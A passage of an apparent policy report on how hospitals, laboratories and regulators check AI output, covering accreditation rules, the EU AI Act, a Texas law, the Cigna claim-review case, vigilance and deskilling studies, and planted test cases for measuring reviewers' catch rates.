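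Researchers could measure how well doctors choose which drafts to check by auditing a random sample of drafts against recordings, then using screen logs to see which faulty drafts doctors had opened for long enough to read. UC Davis is doing a simpler test of whether its editing figures correlate with doctors' ratings of the drafts. That could show whether doctors edit faulty drafts more than sound ones, though it would still rely on doctors to find the faults.

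## Accreditation and legal rules: what they require and what inspections find

Hospitals get little outside direction on how to check AI output. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that it is unclear who in the United States should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. Accreditors, which inspect hospitals and laboratories against published standards, have started to respond, but much of what they have issued is advice rather than requirements.

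### Hospitals and radiology departments

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. According to the National Law Review, the guidance is voluntary but will probably influence future accreditation. The Joint Commission (2025) recommends a process for validating, testing and deploying AI tools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, it also recommends that hospitals voluntarily report AI safety events to independent organisations and name the people who monitor each tool locally. These measures mainly concern how the software performs over time, not how a doctor reviews a single draft or scan.

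The Joint Commission added a certificate in 2026, which is also voluntary (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hospitals can apply without Joint Commission accreditation (MedWrench, *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the programme assesses an organisation's governance, not its AI products or how it uses them. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has policies and people in charge of them, but doesn't measure how many AI errors the staff catch.

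The American College of Radiology (ACR) council approved a more detailed document, a "practice parameter" for imaging AI, at the college's 2026 annual meeting, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. Practice parameters take effect on 1 October of the year they are approved. The ACR describes them as educational tools and "not inflexible rules or requirements of practice", and cautions against using them in lawsuits. They may still matter in court. The ACR cites one case in which the court refused to treat a college standard as a national one, and another in which a concurring judge found such guidelines useful in deciding what a doctor owed a patient.

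Under the parameter, reviewers should be licensed, able to interpret the images without the AI, and trained to judge whether its output is valid. The ACR also recommends against communicating or permanently storing AI output unless such a reviewer has incorporated it into the normal report. A department that followed this advice would in effect have a required check, but the ACR does not specify how long the check should take or whether the radiologist should read the images before seeing the AI output.

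The ACR adds that practices "may" monitor how often radiologists engage with the AI's output and how often they override it. The override rate would measure how often radiologists disagree with the software, but their overrides could either correct its errors or introduce new ones.

Facilities that follow the parameter can earn an ACR designation called ARCH-AI, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. Full accreditation for AI does not exist yet. The council agreed in May 2026 to develop a programme, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the ACR's data science institute is still working on the process and will seek the council's approval.

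### Laboratories

Laboratories face firmer rules. Federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) govern all clinical laboratory testing in the United States. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits laboratories against checklists, in which most items are classed as either "phase one" or the more serious "phase two".

CLIA and CAP require a laboratory to validate a new diagnostic aid before using it on patients, even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. CAP's 2019 teaching case *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology* explains that this applies to AI. The medical director decides how many samples to test and what result is good enough. Albert (2025) confirms that full validation is still required and that CAP was still preparing its guide to implementing AI.

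Validation tests the software, not the person who checks its output. Albert describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston validated an AI tool for prostate biopsies on 318 archived slides, 104 of them malignant. The tool rated every malignant slide as having a high or medium probability of cancer. That is a good result, but with only 104 malignant slides, the true miss rate could still plausibly be almost 3 percent.

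Pathologists in Galveston still review every slide and can overrule the AI. One first examines the slides that the AI has rated medium or high, so that she can order extra stains before the morning deadline. She examines the rest later, knowing that the AI has classified them as benign, which could influence her reading. The validation could not show how often she would notice a cancer that the AI had missed, because the test set contained no such cancers.

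In a teaching case invented by CAP, a pathologist accepts the AI's label of "benign reactive" for a cervical biopsy and overlooks signs of herpes. The software had no category for herpes, so its label was correct within the categories it had. CAP says the pathologist can't necessarily claim that the AI misled him, because users need to know what a system can and can't report. An inspector could review a flawless validation file in that laboratory without learning anything about this kind of error.

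The 2025 edition of the CAP checklists brought changes that affect AI indirectly. CAP revised its section on digital pathology partly to keep up with algorithms and AI (Newitt, 2026). Laboratories must now include digital pathology in their quality management and monitor problems such as scanning failures and differences between diagnoses from glass and digital slides (CAP, *Essential Checklist Updates for Laboratory Accreditation*, 2025). Another new item requires laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks in advance. They should start doing so when they introduce a new method or workflow (Newitt, *2025 checklist*, 2026), which would presumably include an AI tool. The edition's disclaimer about AI only instructs laboratories not to process the checklist's text with AI.

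None of these changes specifies how a pathologist should check an AI's answer, and state rules can omit this too. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) requires laboratories to validate slide scanning, but its only guidance on AI is that diagnostic algorithms may need FDA approval. The federal government has asked for comments on updating CLIA. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, or ADLM (2026), replied that AI tools should meet the same standards of expertise, validation and monitoring as other laboratory tests.

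### Rescreening a tenth of negative smears

CLIA already has a detailed rule for checking work done by people. Congress passed the 1988 amendments after press reports that some laboratories hurried through cervical smears and missed cancers. Under the regulations, a supervisor or another experienced person must rescreen at least 10 percent of the cases that cytotechnologists, who examine smears under a microscope, have called negative. These must include randomly chosen cases and some from women at higher risk, and the laboratory must finish rescreening them before it reports the results.

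The regulations also limit a cytotechnologist to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide at the limit. Each year the laboratory must count the negative cases that rescreening reclassified as abnormal. When a woman is found to have a high-grade abnormality, staff must also re-examine her negative smears from the previous five years. Inspectors can therefore examine evidence of errors as well as signatures.

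Rescreening a random tenth of negative smears catches few errors. Suppose cytotechnologists have passed 100 abnormal smears as negative. The random tenth will contain about ten of them, and a rescreener who finds 70 percent will catch about seven. Even a perfect rescreener would catch only about ten. Adding smears from high-risk women helps if those smears are more likely to contain missed abnormalities.

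A laboratory could instead look briefly at every negative smear, spending about 29 seconds on each in the time it takes to rescreen a tenth of them at 4.8 minutes each. Under the search formula from the theory section, these short looks would catch 11 of the 100 missed abnormalities, compared with 7 from rescreening a tenth.

Studies of Pap smears suggest that quick checks find more than this formula implies. *Metaanalysis of the Accuracy of Rapid Prescreening Relative to Full Screening of Pap Smears* (Arbyn, Schenck and colleagues, 2003) pooled studies in which staff glanced at each slide before someone else screened it fully. The quick look detected about two thirds of the abnormal smears. Smears that a first reader has already missed are probably harder, so a rapid rescreen would find a smaller share of them. But if it found only 30 percent, it would catch 30 of the 100, more than four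 times as many as rescreening a random tenth. Britain's cervical screening laboratories chose rapid review of all negative smears.

A random tenth is more useful for measuring performance because it gives an unbiased sample of what each person has passed, but it needs a lot of cases. If a cytotechnologist passes 5,000 smears as normal in a year and ten are abnormal, the sample will contain one of the ten on average, and in about a third of years it will contain none. This would be less of a problem for a hospital that audited a random tenth of its AI-drafted notes, because errors in those drafts are far more common than missed abnormalities in smears.

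### Peer review of radiology reports

Radiology has a similar requirement. To earn accreditation from the American College of Radiology (ACR), a facility must have a programme in which one physician assesses another's reading of the same examination, and some of the cases must be selected at random. In the ACR's system, RADPEER, a radiologist reading a new scan also looks at the patient's previous scan and scores how much she agrees with the earlier report. This fits easily into ordinary work, but the check is primed because she can see the earlier report when she judges the scan.

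Such programmes record few disagreements. *Rates of Disagreement in Imaging Interpretation in a Group of Community Hospitals* (Siegle and colleagues, 1998) reports an average disagreement rate of 4.4 percent in quality reviews of 11,094 imaging studies.

Blinded rereading gives a very different figure. In *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography (CT) Interpretation*, Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three specialist radiologists reread scans without seeing the original reports. Each reread 30 scans they had originally reported and 30 that the others had reported. The new readings showed major discrepancies with colleagues' reports in 26 percent of cases and with the radiologists' own earlier reports in 32 percent.

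Dividing 4.4 by 26 does not show that ordinary peer review finds a sixth of the errors. The community hospitals reviewed many kinds of examination, while the blinded study used only complex CT scans and counted differences in recommendations as well as missed findings. A discrepancy also doesn't show which report was wrong. Radiologists disagreed with their own earlier readings at least as often as with each other, which suggests that much of the variation came from difficult images rather than careless colleagues.

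Some of the gap probably comes from the way peer review works. Besides being primed, a reviewer may hesitate to give a low score to someone she works with every day, especially if managers use the scores to judge performance. A department could then have complete records and a low recorded error rate because its reviewers are reluctant to mark down colleagues.

In *Peer Feedback, Learning, and Improvement* (2017), Larson, Donnelly and colleagues argue for replacing scores with peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases, including errors and good catches, and discuss them without blame. Managers keep this separate from performance appraisal. The ACR now accepts a documented peer-learning programme in place of scored peer review for accreditation.

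The change should make people more willing to report errors. But the cases they choose to submit are not a random sample, so a department can't use them to estimate how many errors its radiologists make. In its parameter on AI, the ACR advises practices to review adverse events that may involve AI through these same programmes, so those reviews will have the same limitation.

### Europe's AI Act

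Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. AI software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

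Neither article requires a person to review every output, so a hospital could comply by having doctors monitor the system and intervene when they see a problem. The German rule that two radiologists must read every mammogram is much stricter. Naito points out that Article 14 still assumes the people responsible can scrutinise what they approve. He also cites an argument that the article can't solve automation bias for generative models.

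The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The system's logs must identify these people. "Separately" suggests two checks, but the Act doesn't expressly forbid the second person from knowing the first person's answer. It also doesn't require anyone to count the false matches that the two people reject or let through.

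As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied its high-risk rules to uses such as biometric identification from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027. The timetable has been under revision since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analysed 37 British and European policy documents on AI in public services. The documents generally call for testing and human oversight, but they do not consistently cover how outputs get sent to a reviewer, so organisations will have to decide a lot for themselves.

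In an experiment in the same paper, Yorke had a language model sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic, using eight versions of the instructions. She then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging an answer for human review if its confidence score was below 0.99. The versions were all 68 to 70 percent accurate, but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent. Part of the difference came from how the software extracted the score. For 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same answer and it differed from the human coding, so a rule that flagged only disagreements between versions would have missed all of them.

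The task was not medical, but the problem could easily arise in a hospital that requires doctors to check "low-confidence" output. Under the same policy, one hospital could check almost no output while another checked two outputs in five.

### A Texas law on AI-generated records

Texas requires human review more directly. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Civil penalties start at $5,000 for negligent violations and rise to $250,000 for knowing violations committed for financial gain.

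The Texas review requirement goes further than California's law on AI-written messages, which lets a clinic add a disclaimer instead of reviewing them. But it belongs to a provision on diagnosis, so it may not cover an AI scribe that only turns a conversation into a note. The Texas law sets no minimum time for the review and does not require doctors to compare the record with what happened in the visit. If a doctor skims a faulty note and signs it, a regulator would have trouble proving that she had not reviewed it, unless screen logs showed that she had barely opened it.

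The rules discussed so far that set specific duties compare as follows:

| Rule | Is it binding? | Time or independence | Evidence of compliance | Does anyone count errors caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR parameter on imaging AI | No | Neither | Training logs, test results, monitoring data | Optional count of overrides |
| Validation of laboratory AI | Yes | Neither | Validation study | Only the AI's errors in the test |
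| Rescreening of negative smears | Yes | Daily limit on slides | Rescreening records and yearly statistics | Yes |
| Peer review of radiology reports | For ACR accreditation | Neither | Scores or peer-learning records | Disagreements, or cases people submit |
| EU rule on biometric matches | Yes, once it applies | Two separate verifications | System logs | No |
| Texas law on AI-generated records | Yes | Neither | Medical record | No |

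Of these rules, only the smear rule both limits the pace of work and requires laboratories to count what the check finds. It is also the oldest, and it followed a scandal about rushed work.

### Sign-off in seconds at Cigna

A rule that requires a review but doesn't specify how long it should take can lead to very cursory reviews. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described such a case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna, an American health insurer, had a system called PxDx that checked whether the tests and procedures in a claim were ones the company considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If they weren't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who signed the refusal. Under insurance rules in many states, doctors are expected to examine a claim before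 an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that staff signed claims in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

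Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that matched codes, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster. Cigna also said these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, but patients could still face a bill.

If Cigna's description is right, this is not a case of people checking AI, but it still shows what can happen when a rule requires a professional to sign a computer's decisions and nobody limits how quickly they sign. Every refusal carried a doctor's name, but a doctor who doesn't open the file can't find an error that only the file would reveal. The investigation did not establish how many refusals were wrong, so it can't provide a catch rate.

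Cigna's incentives also differed from those in most hospitals, because it saved money when its doctors left a refusal in place. A radiologist gains nothing from missing a cancer, but hospitals that bring in AI to save time do have a milder version of the same conflict, because every extra minute of review reduces the saving. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), which Brady, Allen and colleagues wrote on behalf of five radiology societies, says that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or a department has too few of them to supervise the AI's output.

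### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, and others called for human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement.

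His argument starts from research showing that people are often unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and rarely improve an algorithm's decisions in the way that lawmakers hope. He concludes that if lawmakers permit a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it, and the person can't do so effectively, the condition makes the algorithm look safe without making it safer. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong.

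Much of the medical evidence supports the first step of Green's argument, including the experiments with NHS mammogram readers and with planted errors in drafted messages. But Green wrote about government algorithms in general, and people did correct some of the AI's errors in the German and London mammography studies. The effect therefore has to be measured separately for each task.

Writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human oversight made more sense for narrow AI, which does a single task with a measurable error rate. A general-purpose language model produces open-ended text, for which there may be no settled standard of correctness, and its fluency can persuade the person checking it that the text is right. In medicine, mammography software is close to the narrow kind, since follow-up eventually shows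 which women had cancer. A drafted visit note is closer to the general kind. A review rule that works for mammography software may therefore give false assurance when applied to visit notes, though a recording of the visit can reveal at least the factual errors.

Defenders of required checks can argue that if the law requires a doctor to review every AI-drafted record, the hospital has a reason to give her time to do it, and she has grounds to complain if it doesn't. If the hospital leaves checking to her judgement, it can treat the time she spends on it as her own inefficiency. Requirements also produce records. For example, researchers could compare first and second readers in English breast screening only because the programme required both to enter a decision for every woman.

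This answer works better for some rules than others. CLIA creates a duty to check, protects some of the time needed by limiting the number of slides per day, and generates evidence by requiring yearly counts of reclassified cases. The Texas law creates only the duty. At Cigna, the signature seems to have neither protected time for checking nor produced evidence about errors, which is close to what Green describes.

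Yorke notes that people who know a task well may be better placed than a regulator to design the controls, so leaving details to the organisation is not in itself a sign of failure. A fixed number of minutes per record, for example, would be too long for a two-line message and too short for a complicated discharge summary. Yorke would still require organisations to justify their choices and let others examine them.

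Green's critique applies at least as strongly to policies that rely on human discretion, so it does not support voluntary checks. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve that justification.

Laboratories already meet part of Green's standard when they validate AI on their own slides. To meet it fully, they would also have to test the pathologists who will check the AI, by giving them slides that it got wrong and showing them its rating. The 318 slides in Galveston included only two such errors, both false alarms, so the test would need many more cases.

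## Change over time: whether required checks weaken as they become routine

A hospital that tested its reviewers before adopting an AI tool, as Green recommends, would learn how well they check its output at the start. Their catch rate could still fall later, for reasons that people often confuse. Attention can fade during a long session, effort can drop over months as checking becomes a habit, and skill can decline if the AI always does the first read. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a reviewer who stays alert all afternoon may still be more careless than she was last year.

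### Attention during a session

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Psychologists have found the same decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, in many laboratory tasks. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites rules that limit how long people search without a break, to 10 to 15 minutes for cervical screeners and 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners.

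The largest medical test of the idea is the English trial whose records Cooper's team later used. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues studied 360 readers at 46 centres, who examined mammograms from almost 1.2 million women over a year. The mammograms come in batches of about 35 women, and the two readers of each batch normally follow the same order. If attention fades, both are least alert for the same women at the end of the batch. In randomly chosen batches, the trial's software reversed the order for one reader, so each would be fresh for the women the other saw last. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, predicted that these batches would yield more cancers.

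A breast screening trial found no clear evidence that required second readings weaken with repetition. Screening found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order, according to NIHR. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The upper end would mean four extra cancers per 10,000 women, about half of what a second reader adds in England, so the trial did not rule out a small benefit from using opposite orders. Readers disagreed equally often either way.

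The 2024 paper tested directly for a decline by following readers in the same trial through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Sensitivity did not change significantly. For every five further cases, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If the lower limit is compounded, the odds could fall by at most about 5 percent over a batch of 40 cases, but by up to 21 percent over 200. The evidence against fading attention is therefore strong for ordinary batches and weaker for very long sessions.

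Readers did change in other ways. They wanted to recall 4.66 percent of women at the start of a session, 3.99 percent by the 40th case and 3.24 percent by the 200th. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Both patterns also appeared in readers who took the batch in reverse, so the order of the women can't explain them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers become less willing to call a case suspicious, much as people do when targets are rare. In England, the drop in recalls was mostly among healthy women. They also cite a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which readers found about 5 percent fewer cancers over the first 100 cases, though false alarms fell by 19 percent.

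This evidence doesn't show what happens over years. The trial compared cases early and late in a session, and a reader whose standards had slipped since 2010 would apply the lower standard to both. The readers also set their own pace, chose their own breaks and read images without AI. They had much more control over their work than a doctor who has to approve 60 drafted messages between appointments.

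### Effort over months

Studies of electronic alerts may indicate how people respond to repeated demands. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of them were repeats. But when the clinics introduced a new alert, acceptance did not decline over time. By contrast, Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, ran a trial of alerts about patients who might join a clinical study and found that doctors' responses fell gradually over 36 weeks.

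Repetition and the passage of time may have different effects. A hospital could slow the decline in acceptance by sending fewer pointless alerts, which it couldn't do if the decline came from familiarity alone. Acceptance is also a poor measure of how carefully clinicians check alerts, since a clinician who learns that an alert is usually wrong has good reason to dismiss it.

The surgical safety checklist is closer to a required check. Before an operation, the team confirms details such as the patient's identity and the incision site. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced it at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

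Ontario made its hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

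Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, replied in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the Ontario teams had probably not really used the checklist. Reports can overstate use. In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues observed 142 operations at a children's hospital that had recorded full completion of the steps before the first incision. On average, the teams carried out four of the 13 steps, and no team carried out all 13.

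Leape's explanation is weak in that it can be used to excuse any checklist's disappointing results. If a rule reliably leads busy teams to merely tick boxes, a hospital should count that as an effect of the rule when deciding whether to adopt it. Ontario's result also has simpler explanations. Its death rate was already less than half that of the eight original hospitals, which left less room for improvement, and the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death.

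South Carolina introduced surgical checklists more slowly and let hospitals choose whether to join a long programme of training and local adaptation. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* that the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent elsewhere in the state. Hospitals that volunteer for and finish such a programme may have been improving anyway. Because hospitals made the choice, the result also provides little evidence about surgeons who decide case by case whether to use a checklist.

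The Ontario study covered only the first three months of compulsory checks, so it can't show that they become a formality over time, though it is sometimes cited as proof that they do. If teams were treating the checks as a formality, they had started almost at once. The Sydney nurses almost always primed their colleagues, but this doesn't show a decline either, because nobody had measured how they checked when the rule was new.

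### Clinicians' agreement with AI over time

Very few studies follow the same people as they get used to an AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session and measure reliance immediately afterwards. Even the German mammography study covered less than two years of use.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring whether a required check weakens over time. At each of two NHS sites, four readers reviewed 180 old chest X-rays with the output of commercial AI, in ten sessions over three months. They had to accept or reject the AI's findings for every image.

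At one site, agreement with the AI began at about 72 percent and stayed flat. At the other it rose, from about 70 percent at the start to 83 percent by the tenth session, according to the fitted model. The readers at the stable site were experienced radiographers with dedicated time for the reviews, while those at the other site were senior trainee radiologists who did the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work. The contrast suggests that protected time helps, but the two groups also differed in profession and experience.

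The rise itself is uncertain. The model allowed for readers starting at different levels but applied the same rate of change to all of them, which can make a trend in four people look more certain than it is. On individual charts, one reader drifted towards the AI and one drifted away from it, but neither crossed the limits the researchers had set for a real change.

Luis and colleagues also had no correct answers for the X-rays, so they couldn't tell whether readers agreed with the AI more often because they had grown complacent or because they had learned that it was usually right. In interviews reported in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described learning with practice which findings the software tended to get wrong, rechecking those carefully and moving faster through the rest. That would raise agreement without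 letting more errors through, provided that the software kept making the same kinds of mistake, which it might not do after an update.

The longest record for AI-written notes comes from Capio, a health care provider in Sweden. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, analysed how 1,295 clinicians edited their drafts over 18 months. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds in each clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. These times exclude 138,196 notes, about 59 percent of the total, for which the software recorded no editing. Clinicians may have used those drafts unchanged, edited them later in the medical record system or discarded them.

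The steady editing time is therefore only weak evidence that clinicians did not sign more drafts unread over time, since most unread drafts would be among the notes left out. The usual limits of editing data also apply, and clinicians may have settled into their habits within the first two months, too early for the comparison to show a change. The software's safeguards also matter, because clinicians can't transfer a note until a compulsory review period has passed, and managers can see how often staff edit. Several of the study's authors are affiliated with the vendor, although the author who ran the statistics is not.

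### Skill when the AI does the first read

To catch a cancer or polyp that the AI missed, a doctor has to be able to find it herself. If years of help from AI make her worse at this, she will catch fewer of the AI's misses however hard she tries, even if she is required to check every case.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor searches. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

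Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

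A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the many other things that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back on their own.

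Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, higher than the rate without AI in the same months but below the rate before the AI arrived. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that doctors became less vigilant and the AI made up for only part of the loss. If they are right, randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy, because using AI on other days had made doctors in the comparison groups less vigilant. The data fit both explanations. Sánchez treats the study as an early signal and adds that it doesn't show whether any loss lasts.

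A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after the doctors had used it |
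|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. Three of the six found fewer polyps at the end and three found more.

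The two studies also addressed slightly different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be of limited help to hospitals, which are unlikely to give up AI and need the doctors who use it every day to spot its mistakes.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a longer period of continued AI use, with 4,712 matched examinations over three years at a Japanese hospital. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors naturally improve over three years, which could have masked a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial,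 notes that the research team included developers of the software.

The one study that found a decline had a serious alternative explanation, and the two that found none could have missed a small decline. All three measured detection without AI, which is only part of what a checker does. None measured how often doctors using AI found adenomas that it had failed to mark.

### Planted cases

A completion record can't reveal erosion, because by definition staff go on completing the check. Counting the errors they correct is not enough either. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in a year, and reviewers who sign off every output correct 140 of them. Two years later the AI has improved and the reviewers have grown careless:

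| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs signed off | 100% | 100% |
| Errors the reviewers corrected | 140 | 60 |
| Planted errors caught | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Errors the AI really made | 200 | 120 |
| Errors that reached patients | 60 | 60 |

The hospital can see only the first three rows. Without the planted errors, a manager would see corrections fall from 140 to 60 and might credit the better software. If she assumed that reviewers still caught 70 percent of errors, she would estimate that about 26 had got through. The planted errors show that the catch rate has dropped to 50 percent, so she can work out that 60 actually got through. The AI makes 40 percent fewer errors than before, but patients are no safer because reviewers miss just as many.

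Airports already use a similar method, in which software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Cymek describes this as a way both to test screeners and to make them see threats more often. Researchers have also used the images to measure screeners' performance during live work. In one study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many of the fake weapons as screeners who stopped after 20 minutes.

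Planted images can also give false reassurance. Airports routinely use them, yet in an undercover test, screeners missed more than 70 percent of the mock knives, guns and explosives that testers carried through. A fake image may be easier to spot than a real object that someone has deliberately hidden. In a hospital, the planted errors would have to resemble the ones the AI actually makes, and the best source is probably its own past mistakes.

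By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a hospital would need about 90 planted cases in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent in the share of errors caught, and about 350 to detect a fall from 70 to 60 percent. A large department could manage 350 over a year, but few individual doctors would see enough to be judged fairly. The hospital would also have to withdraw every planted case before it reached a real patient's record, and pay for the reviewers' time.

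Evans and colleagues showed that inserting mammograms into ordinary clinical work is feasible. Nobody seems to have used the method to follow checks of medical AI over several years, so the idea that it could detect those checks weakening is still an inference from how it works.

### Other ways to detect or slow a decline

Outside tests such as PERFORMS, which use mammograms with known answers, measure whether readers can still find cancers when they know they are being tested, but not how hard they try in routine work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that performance in experiments does not match performance in the clinic, which is a good reason to use both outside tests and planted cases. If performance on planted cases declines but test scores hold steady, the likely problem is effort or lack of time. If both decline, readers may be losing skill.

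Random rereading uses real cases, so nobody has to invent errors. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that if AI is allowed to clear X-rays by itself, radiologists should report a random selection of them as a continuing audit. That would measure the AI's errors. To measure the human check, a hospital would have to reread outputs that a person had already approved, without showing the second reader that person's decision or the AI's. Hiding them matters because reviewers in ordinary radiology peer review, who can see the earlier report, record few disagreements. Where errors are rare, most rereads will confirm correct results.

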